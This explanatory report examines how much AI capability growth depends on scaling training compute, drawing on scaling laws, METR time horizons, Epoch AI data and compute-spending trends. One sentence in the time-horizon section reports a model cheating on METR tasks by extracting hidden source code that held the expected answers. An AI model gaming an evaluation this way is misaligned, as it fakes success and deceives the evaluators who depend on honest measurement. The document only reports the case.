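# Does AI progress depend on scaling training compute?

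## What training compute and effective compute are, and how capability is measured

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers do to produce a finished AI model. Developers have increased it about four- to fivefold a year, and over the same years their models have gone from completing sentences to carrying out software projects. Researchers agree that the increase in compute helped cause this improvement, but they disagree about how much it contributed and what would happen to progress if developers could no longer raise training compute so fast.

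Many forecasts of AI progress extend a trend line that depends on a steady rise in compute, but spending on chips and data centres cannot multiply every year for ever. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assumed that capability grows in proportion to compute and used OpenAI's own spending projections. In their model, AI systems that can complete month-long software tasks half the time arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend simply continues. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the trend line, contains a milder guess that limits on compute would slow growth somewhat and extra investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. A forecaster who thinks that AI systems already do much of the research would expect an even smaller delay.

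### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second.

A language model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted what one token costs. As the model processes the token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction costs about twice as much again, so another 4. Hence the usual estimate:

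C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) built Chinchilla to test their theory in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. They intended its training budget to match that of Gopher, an older and larger model, which they put at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. For Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens), the rule gives only 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, which is an eighth too low, but an error of that size matters little when comparing budgets that differ by factors of thousands.

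### What more compute buys

In pre-training, the long first stage, the model predicts the next token of a text over and over. Developers score it by its loss, which is lower the more probability the model gave to the token that really came next. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that the loss falls as a power of compute, provided the developer divides the compute well between model size and data:

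L ∝ C^(−0.05)

A relation of this form is a scaling law. The exponent is tiny, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. The finding was so useful because the curve held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. A developer could train a few small models, extend the curve, and estimate the loss a very expensive model would reach before paying to train it.

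A scaling law is a fitted curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, adds a minimum below which no amount of compute can reduce the loss, and treats the law as a local description whose slope can differ between experimental regimes. Loss is also only an indirect measure of capability. A scaling law predicts how well a model guesses the next token, but not which tasks the model can do.

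Dividing the compute well turned out to be harder than Kaplan and colleagues had thought. For ten times the budget they advised a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by a little over 3 times each. One of their three methods was to fit a formula with a separate term for each:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

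L₀ is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is not fully predictable. The term with N is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the term with D is the penalty for too little training text. For a fixed C, a larger N means a smaller D, and the loss is lowest where neither penalty is much larger than the other. Training at that point, which is roughly 20 tokens per parameter, is called compute-optimal.

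The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the colours of the dots in a figure and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and its constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which disagreed with the original paper's other two methods. The corrected constants (L₀ = 1.82, α = 0.35, β = 0.37) imply about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tried three interpretations of the test models' parameter counts, which differed by up to 15 percent, and the ratio stayed near 20 each time.

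With the corrected constants, the calculated loss is 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which used nearly the same compute. The difference in loss is small, but Gopher scored 60.0 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent.

Many developers now deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't include the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a small model trained far beyond this ratio is cheap to use.

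### Effective compute

Chinchilla beat Gopher without more compute, mostly through a better division of the same budget. Effective compute is a way of putting a number on improvements like this. In the definition that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, use, one algorithm is twice as good as another if it reaches the same result with half the compute. By that standard, they calculate, the switch from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's was worth a factor of two to four for the largest models of the time. "Algorithm" is a broad word here, and covers the model's design, the training procedure and often the choice of data. If A is how many times more efficient the algorithms are than those of some reference year, then

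effective compute = A × C

Suppose that each year developers use 4 times as much training compute and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 12-fold (4 × 3) in one year and 144-fold in two. The factor of 3 is rounded from Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of pre-training performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

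Because the factors multiply, we compare their shares of the growth by counting doublings. A factor of 4 is two doublings and a factor of 3 is about 1.6, so compute accounts for 2 of the 3.6 doublings each year, or 56 percent.

Multiplying A by C is convenient, but it assumes that A is the same for small and enormous training runs, which may not be true. Some methods barely help small models but help large ones a great deal. With a method like that, only developers who already had a large C would get the factor of 3. The formula also doesn't show where A comes from. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which also use compute.

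### Four uses of the same chips

Developers use their chips for several jobs, and people arguing about "compute" can misunderstand each other because they have different jobs in mind. The first job is pre-training, and the next is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader (often a program) scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters towards whatever worked. Training compute is the total compute used in these two stages to produce the finished model.

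Experiment compute is the compute a developer uses for trial runs, failed runs and tests of new ideas. Adding it to training compute gives total research compute, which Whitfill and colleagues track for OpenAI. Their total excludes inference compute, the FLOP a trained model uses when somebody runs it. Because a developer can move chips from one job to another, its pre-training compute may stay flat while its total research compute grows quickly.

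Inference uses little compute per token, about 2 FLOP per parameter, because it runs the model without adjusting its parameters. Chinchilla would have to process 4.2 trillion tokens, three times its training text, before inference had used as much compute as pre-training. A service with many users can reach that point, and it gets there sooner if the model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer.

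### Time horizon

To compare capability with compute over many years, researchers need a measure that still distinguishes between models as they improve. Most benchmarks don't, because a fixed set of test questions is too hard for every model at first and too easy for every good model a few years later. In both cases, the models' scores are too similar to compare them.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by measuring how long a task takes a person, using a procedure described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as the task's length, and for some it relies on expert estimates. It runs the AI model six times on each task, then fits a logistic (S-shaped)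 curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The time horizon is based on how long tasks take human professionals, though people often mistake it for the time an AI system can work on its own. The systems usually finish much faster than the professionals did. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

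Time horizon estimates are also rough. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the researchers behind the measure, who cited this example in January when writing for METR (2026), trusts the slope of the trend over several years far more than any one point on it. He adds that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that a 50 percent success rate is useless for work where errors have serious consequences or are hard to spot.

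As models reached the longest tasks in the suite, analysts' choices began to affect the results more. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of older models by less. In June, METR (2026) reported that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how to treat runs in which the model had cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. By then, METR was marking all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

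*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's updated measurements. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One open-ended task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. So the older time horizons describe well-defined work that a program can grade. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's records of their own AI use to argue that horizons on real work are much shorter than forecasts based on METR's chart imply, and that at OpenAI they have also grown more slowly than those forecasts imply. If he is right, AI capability, whose link to compute is in dispute, has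 grown more slowly than the chart suggests.

Researchers usually report the growth of the horizon as a doubling time, and the growth of compute as a yearly factor. To turn a doubling time of T days into a yearly factor:

yearly factor = 2^(365/T)

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used a doubling time of 218 days, which gives a yearly growth factor of 2^1.67, or 3.2. A doubling time of four months gives a factor of 8. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a press figure of 3.6 months for the November update, which would give a factor of 10. By the same formula, the effective compute in the earlier example, which grows twelvefold a year, doubles every 102 days.

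Modest differences in T soon add up. The 2025 post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extends both trends to tasks that take one working month (167 hours). AI systems would reach that level at the end of 2029 if the time horizon doubles every seven months, and at the end of 2027 if it doubles every four.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other common measure makes one scale out of many benchmarks. No model has taken every test, but enough of them have taken overlapping tests that a statistician can place them all, much as one can rank two chess players who never met from their results against shared opponents. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave the method in a single line:

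expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. A computer then searches for the set of values that best reproduces all the known scores at once, which in the paper meant 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

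Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those numbers are arbitrary, so a score that is 10 percent higher does not mean a model is 10 percent more capable, but a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Steady growth in the ECI thus corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. The two measures agree fairly well. In a straight-line fit, the capability scores of Ho and colleagues account for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

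The ECI is useful for studying the role of compute because its calculation uses neither release dates nor training compute. If ECI scores turn out to follow compute, that pattern is not an artifact of the calculation.

The index reduces capability to a single number, which hides differences between skills. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall capability predicts, and several do worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A model that excels at one specialty can still get a low score. Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, those models trail the leaders by more than the index shows. The intervals around neighbouring scores also overlap, so the scores alone can't reliably rank those models. In Epoch's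 table, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7 (interval 159.0 to 164.9) and Claude Fable 5 has 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8).

Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, an online reference entry, warns against comparing AECI scores directly with Epoch's.

### Four meanings of "depends on compute"

The claim that AI progress depends on compute may be about how much of the past growth in capability came from growth in training compute. In the worked example, growth in training compute accounted for 56 percent of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues (2024) likewise attribute more of the gains from 2012 to 2023 to compute than to algorithms.

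Compute's share of past growth is not enough to predict the effect of a compute slowdown. Suppose compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling, which is half as many doublings. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective compute grows sixfold a year, and progress keeps 72 percent of its former pace. But if algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute, and that slows too, algorithms might improve only about 1.7 times a year. Effective compute then grows about 3.5 times a year, which is half the former pace. Past growth is the same in both cases. If capability speeds up while compute grows at a steady rate, faster compute growth cannot be the reason, but capability might still stall if compute stopped growing.

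Compute may also matter as a threshold, meaning a minimum amount that a given capability requires. With a fixed algorithm there is such a minimum, since the compute-optimal run by definition reaches a given loss with the least compute. Better algorithms lower the minimum. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the minimum falls to a third after one year and to a twenty-seventh after three, as long as the gains hold at small scale. How low it can go is an open question that matters to anyone who hopes to control dangerous capabilities by controlling chips.

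The *frontier* sense concerns the first model to reach a new level of capability. A developer who matches an existing model knows that the level is reachable, can read what others have published, and can train on text generated by stronger models. The yearly fall in the compute that such developers need is catch-up progress. It can be very fast even while the first model to reach each new level still requires one of the largest training runs in the world, so matching last year's best model with little compute is weak evidence about how much compute next year's best model will need.

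## How fast training compute has grown, and what could slow it

Researchers on every side of this dispute rely largely on the same database of training runs, which Epoch AI maintains. Sevilla and Roldán reviewed it for Epoch AI in 2024 and concluded that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Compute for notable models, which include highly cited, record-setting and widely used ones, grew by a factor of 4.1 a year from 2010 to May 2024. For the ten largest language models at any given time, it grew by a factor of 5.0 a year after mid-2020, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 7.3.

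Training compute for the ten largest models of any kind grew faster before 2018 than after. The size of the slowdown depends on whether two outliers are included, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, Go-playing systems that used most of their compute on simulated games. After 2018, compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year without them and 3.3 with them. Sevilla and Roldán suspect that early developers could scale up quickly because their experiments were tiny compared with the hardware they could already get, but they aren't confident of this.

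The rule that the largest training run grows 4 to 5 times a year was also tested on past models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4 times a year predicts a largest run of 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and growth of 5 times a year predicts 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is between the two predictions.

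Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with an interval of 4x to 6x. This is almost the same as the earlier figure. On this record, growth has been fast and steady, with no sign that it sped up after 2024.

The record is thin for exactly those years, though. The two largest runs in it belong to xAI: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 came out 2.3 years after GPT-4 with 24 times the compute, so the yearly factor is

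24^(1/2.3) ≈ 4.0

Stopping at Grok 3, which came out five months earlier with nearly as much compute, gives a factor of about 5.

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and there seems to be no public estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model released in 2026. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have passed 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. A developer may have done a run of that size without disclosing it, or growth may have slowed. OpenAI, for example, used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's.

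### How outsiders estimate a training run

When a developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, the 6 × N × D rule is enough. Meta did so for Llama 3.1 405B, which works out at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Most leading developers no longer publish these numbers, so analysts count chips instead:

C ≈ number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. They lose the rest waiting for data or for each other.

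Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At full speed that would be 8.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a total of 5 × 10²⁶ implies a utilisation of 56 percent, which is high. At 30 percent, a more usual assumption, the same hours give 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the yearly growth factor for training compute since GPT-4 falls from 4 to 3. Calculating with 8-bit numbers doubles the peak speed, which could explain the higher total. The hours are uncertain too, because Epoch AI scaled them up from Grok 3's based on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI calls vague.

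When even the chips used to train a model are unknown, analysts can estimate its compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the unknown model's score. In tests on known models, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 times too high. The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from this method. These estimates can't be used to test whether capability follows compute, because the method assumes that it does.

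Different methods of estimating a model's training compute can give quite different results. The same list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To estimate what the model cost, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The midpoints of those ranges, at 30 percent utilisation, give about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the list's figure. A threefold difference hardly matters when measuring the 10,000-fold growth since 2020, but it can mislead anyone comparing two models released a year apart.

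### What the growth consists of

Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or using faster ones. Since 2018, according to Epoch AI, the number of chips in a frontier run has grown by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41.

The split looks different in money. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown by 2.4 a year since 2016. Epoch AI now puts cost growth at 3.5 a year, and finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 1.49 times as much performance each year since 2023. Multiplied together, those two factors give 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute. Longer runs also cost more, so part of the 3.5 is really run length. Taking it out leaves a rough three-way split:

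5.2 ≈ 2.3 (spending per day of training) × 1.5 (FLOP per dollar) × 1.5 (length of the run)

Half of the doublings in training compute come from higher daily spending, a quarter from more compute per dollar, and a quarter from longer training runs. These shares are approximate because the estimates for the three factors cover different periods.

Of the sources of growth in training compute, longer training runs will reach their limit soonest. Outsiders guess that GPT-4 trained for about 100 days. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that runs get about 1.4 times longer each year. At that pace, a 100-day run would become a year-long one in just under four years. Epoch AI thinks runs much longer than a year are unlikely, because developers would want to start again with the better algorithms available by then. Without longer runs, growth in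 training compute would fall from 5.2 times a year to about 3.5 times, unless developers enlarge their clusters faster or join several together, as they did for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Most research compute goes to experiments

The final training run takes up a small part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and nearly $2 billion on compute for serving customers. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that never came out. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

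Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the analysis for two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully tuned final run does.

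Developers could shift much more of their compute to final training runs. A developer that raised the final run's share from 10% to 40% could quadruple that run's compute without adding chips, but it could do this only once and would have less compute left for experiments. The number of chips a developer has is therefore a poor guide to the size of its next training run.

Total compute is easier to track than training compute. OpenAI has disclosed that the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into a 17-fold rise in computing power over two years, or about fourfold a year. The share used for research fell from well over half in 2024 to about half in 2025, with the rest serving customers. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending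 on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. If rental prices per unit of compute fell in line with improvements in chips, the 2025 spending bought about 2.7 times as much compute as the 2024 spending, which is well below the growth in OpenAI's total compute.

Anthropic leans further towards research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27 percent went to serving customers, and at least 66 percent went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides that 66 percent. It also told investors that customers want more compute than it has, so every chip it gives to research is one it could have used to earn money. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026),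 the number of tokens the world's chips can serve grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. If that continues, customer demand may limit training compute well before engineering constraints do.

### Lead times

Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that compute growth would slow soon, and their argument starts with investors. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, and it would cost at least a thousand times more. So investors will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait until the resulting models reach the market, look at the returns and then decide on the next step. But the larger the step, the longer it takes to build:

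| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

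Every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay, so developers wait longer each time to see the returns, and growth slows. Edelman and Ho applied this to a developer's whole stock of chips. When they wrote, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but the delays push that to about 2035. They thought training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave training a larger share of their chips.

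Builders can sometimes go much faster than the table suggests. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and a developer can apply for permits before it has the money. Edelman and Ho acknowledge that a tenfold increase might add only four months. Investors might also find a way to judge returns without waiting for the product, in which case the argument's main premise would no longer hold.

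The delays look about right, as Epoch AI now estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes 2.1 years to build. But the assumption that investors wait has not held up so far. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget and well above growth by a factor of 2.2 a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that its compute spending is growing by a factor of 4 a year. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so it places each order before it has seen the returns on the last one.

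Growth in the world's supply of AI chips has slowed, however. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between two generations of Nvidia chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world's stock of chips has grown, by taking a larger share of that stock.

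### Power, memory chips and data

Money aside, how large a training run could anyone carry out? Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study from 2024, estimates the largest run that each of four physical constraints would allow by the end of the decade:

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, with several sites linked | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
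| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Latency limits how fast a training run can go, because its steps must happen in sequence and each takes some minimum time however many chips share the work. The study concludes that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will likely be possible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Reaching it by mid-2030 would require training compute to grow by a factor of 3.3 a year, which is slower than the historical rate. Growth by a factor of 5 a year would lead to 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP by then, near the top of the range that power constraints would allow.

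Power is the constraint most likely to limit training compute first. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts in total, or about 1,700 watts per chip including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. By 2030, however, chips should do about 4 times as much work per watt, 8-bit arithmetic should double that, and making the run 3 times as long would cut the power needed to a third. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1 405B, or 6 gigawatts. In a later paper with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI gave a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts.

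Today's largest data centers have a power capacity of close to one gigawatt. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site at the end of 2025 could do more than 20 such runs a month. The same site would need about five weeks to supply all the compute used to train Grok 4. So if nobody has trained a model with far more compute than Grok 4, a shortage of hardware is unlikely to be the whole reason.

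Connecting a data centre to the grid may be harder than constructing the building. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

The 2024 study projected that memory and packaging would limit AI chip production more than making the processors would. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside the processor to supply it with data fast enough, and a factory has to package the two together very precisely. Both the memory and the packaging capacity were in short supply. Supply has grown since, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. The study projected that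 by 2030 developers could devote the equivalent of 100 million H100s to training, with a range from 20 to 400 million. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, across all buyers and uses.

### Who pays

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production does. To keep their compute growing fourfold, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with chips improving. Doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion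 in 2030, about 7 percent of what the world economy produces today. Josh You, who made the estimate, thinks that is possible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

The $1 trillion figure for 2027 is only a forecast. The large cloud companies spent $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed their capital spending on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or draw on savings. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), using Anthropic as its case, argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

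Anthropic's compute commitments could total as much as $807 billion, by MarketWatch's count. Reuters, working from an earlier confidential prospectus, reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 percent of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. The two totals cover different things, and IBTimes UK notes that part of the spending falls between 2031 and 2045, so they overstate how much compute will arrive this decade. Even so, Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the hardware is in place.

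Anthropic's revenue would have to catch up with the cost of those five deals. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) puts the company's revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 at $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion. The third-quarter pace comes to $67 billion a year, two thirds of the cost of the deals, and quarterly growth had already slowed from 147 percent to 45 percent.

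If spending on training runs stopped growing and the runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, by a factor of 1.49 a year. That is 0.6 doublings a year instead of 2.4, a fourfold slowdown. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, similarly forecasts that compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that rate, repeating the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years.

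## The view that capability grows in proportion to compute

How much a slowdown in compute would hold back AI depends on how closely capability follows compute. METR's Megan Kinniment told IEEE Spectrum that METR's forecasts only extend the trend and don't account for changes in compute scaling. Whitfill and colleagues tried to account for them with a small mathematical model. In their model, time horizon grows in proportion to compute, so if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of time horizon halves too.

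### Two steady trends

The model starts from two simplified patterns in the data, which economists call "stylized facts". Time horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months, and total research compute also grew at a constant rate over roughly the same years.

Developers don't publish their total research compute, so Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's. They took its spending from its nonprofit tax returns and Epoch AI's data, then converted dollars into FLOP by guessing which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how much of their peak speed it got. On a logarithmic chart from 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons both follow roughly straight lines, with nearly the same slope. The model depends on the lines being straight, but not on their slopes being equal.

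Both lines are less certain than they look on the chart. The compute line depends on the guesses about chips and prices. When METR revised its task suite in January, it found that the horizon trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks (METR, 2026). METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. Horizons have also grown faster than the seven-month trend since 2024, which weakens the claim of a constant rate.

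### From compute to time horizon

The model has two equations. In the first, time horizon depends on effective compute and nothing else:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier that turns training compute into effective compute. F is an unknown function that need only be smooth. Doubling C therefore has the same effect on the horizon as doubling A.

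The second equation describes how algorithms improve. The economist Charles Jones proposed this kind of equation in 1995 to model how research produces new ideas. Research labour is the usual input, but Whitfill and colleagues use experiment compute, E, instead:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Both are positive. Dividing by A turns the yearly improvement into a growth rate:

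growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

If experiment compute stays fixed, progress slows as A rises. With β = 1, doubling A halves its growth rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites research on the same pattern in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady improvement has required more and more research effort.

So A can grow steadily only if E grows as well. When algorithms run ahead of experiment compute, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows. When they fall behind, progress speeds up. Eventually the two terms grow equally fast, and then

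growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of any departure from this steady state disappears within months. With λ = 1 and experiment compute quadrupling every year, half disappears in six months. If experiment compute only doubles every year, this takes twelve months, so algorithmic progress would keep some of its old pace for a while after compute growth slowed.

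To join the two equations we need an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one percent. Let γ be the elasticity of time horizon with respect to effective compute. The growth rates of A and C add up to the growth rate of effective compute, so

growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

The steady-state result replaces the growth rate of A with λ/β times the growth rate of E. Suppose also that training compute and experiment compute each keep a fixed share of total research compute. C and E then grow at the same rate as the total:

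growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total research compute

If horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, as the stylized facts say, then γ must also have been constant, rather than different for small and large models. Only a power law has a constant elasticity, so Y ∝ (A × C)^γ. The factor γ × (1 + λ/β) is then a single constant, c, and the horizon grows c times as fast as compute.

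Growth rates here are proportional to doublings per year, so halving the growth rate turns fourfold yearly growth into twofold and a doubling time of seven months into one of fourteen. For OpenAI, c is close to 1, because the two lines on the chart have nearly the same slope.

Suppose compute and horizon both double every seven months. Getting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes to a working month of 167 hours then takes 6.2 doublings, or 3.6 years. If compute slows to doubling every fourteen months, so does the horizon, and reaching a working month takes 7.2 years. If compute grew only as fast as chips improve, by a factor of 1.49 a year, the horizon would double every 21 months, and reaching a working month would take almost 11 years.

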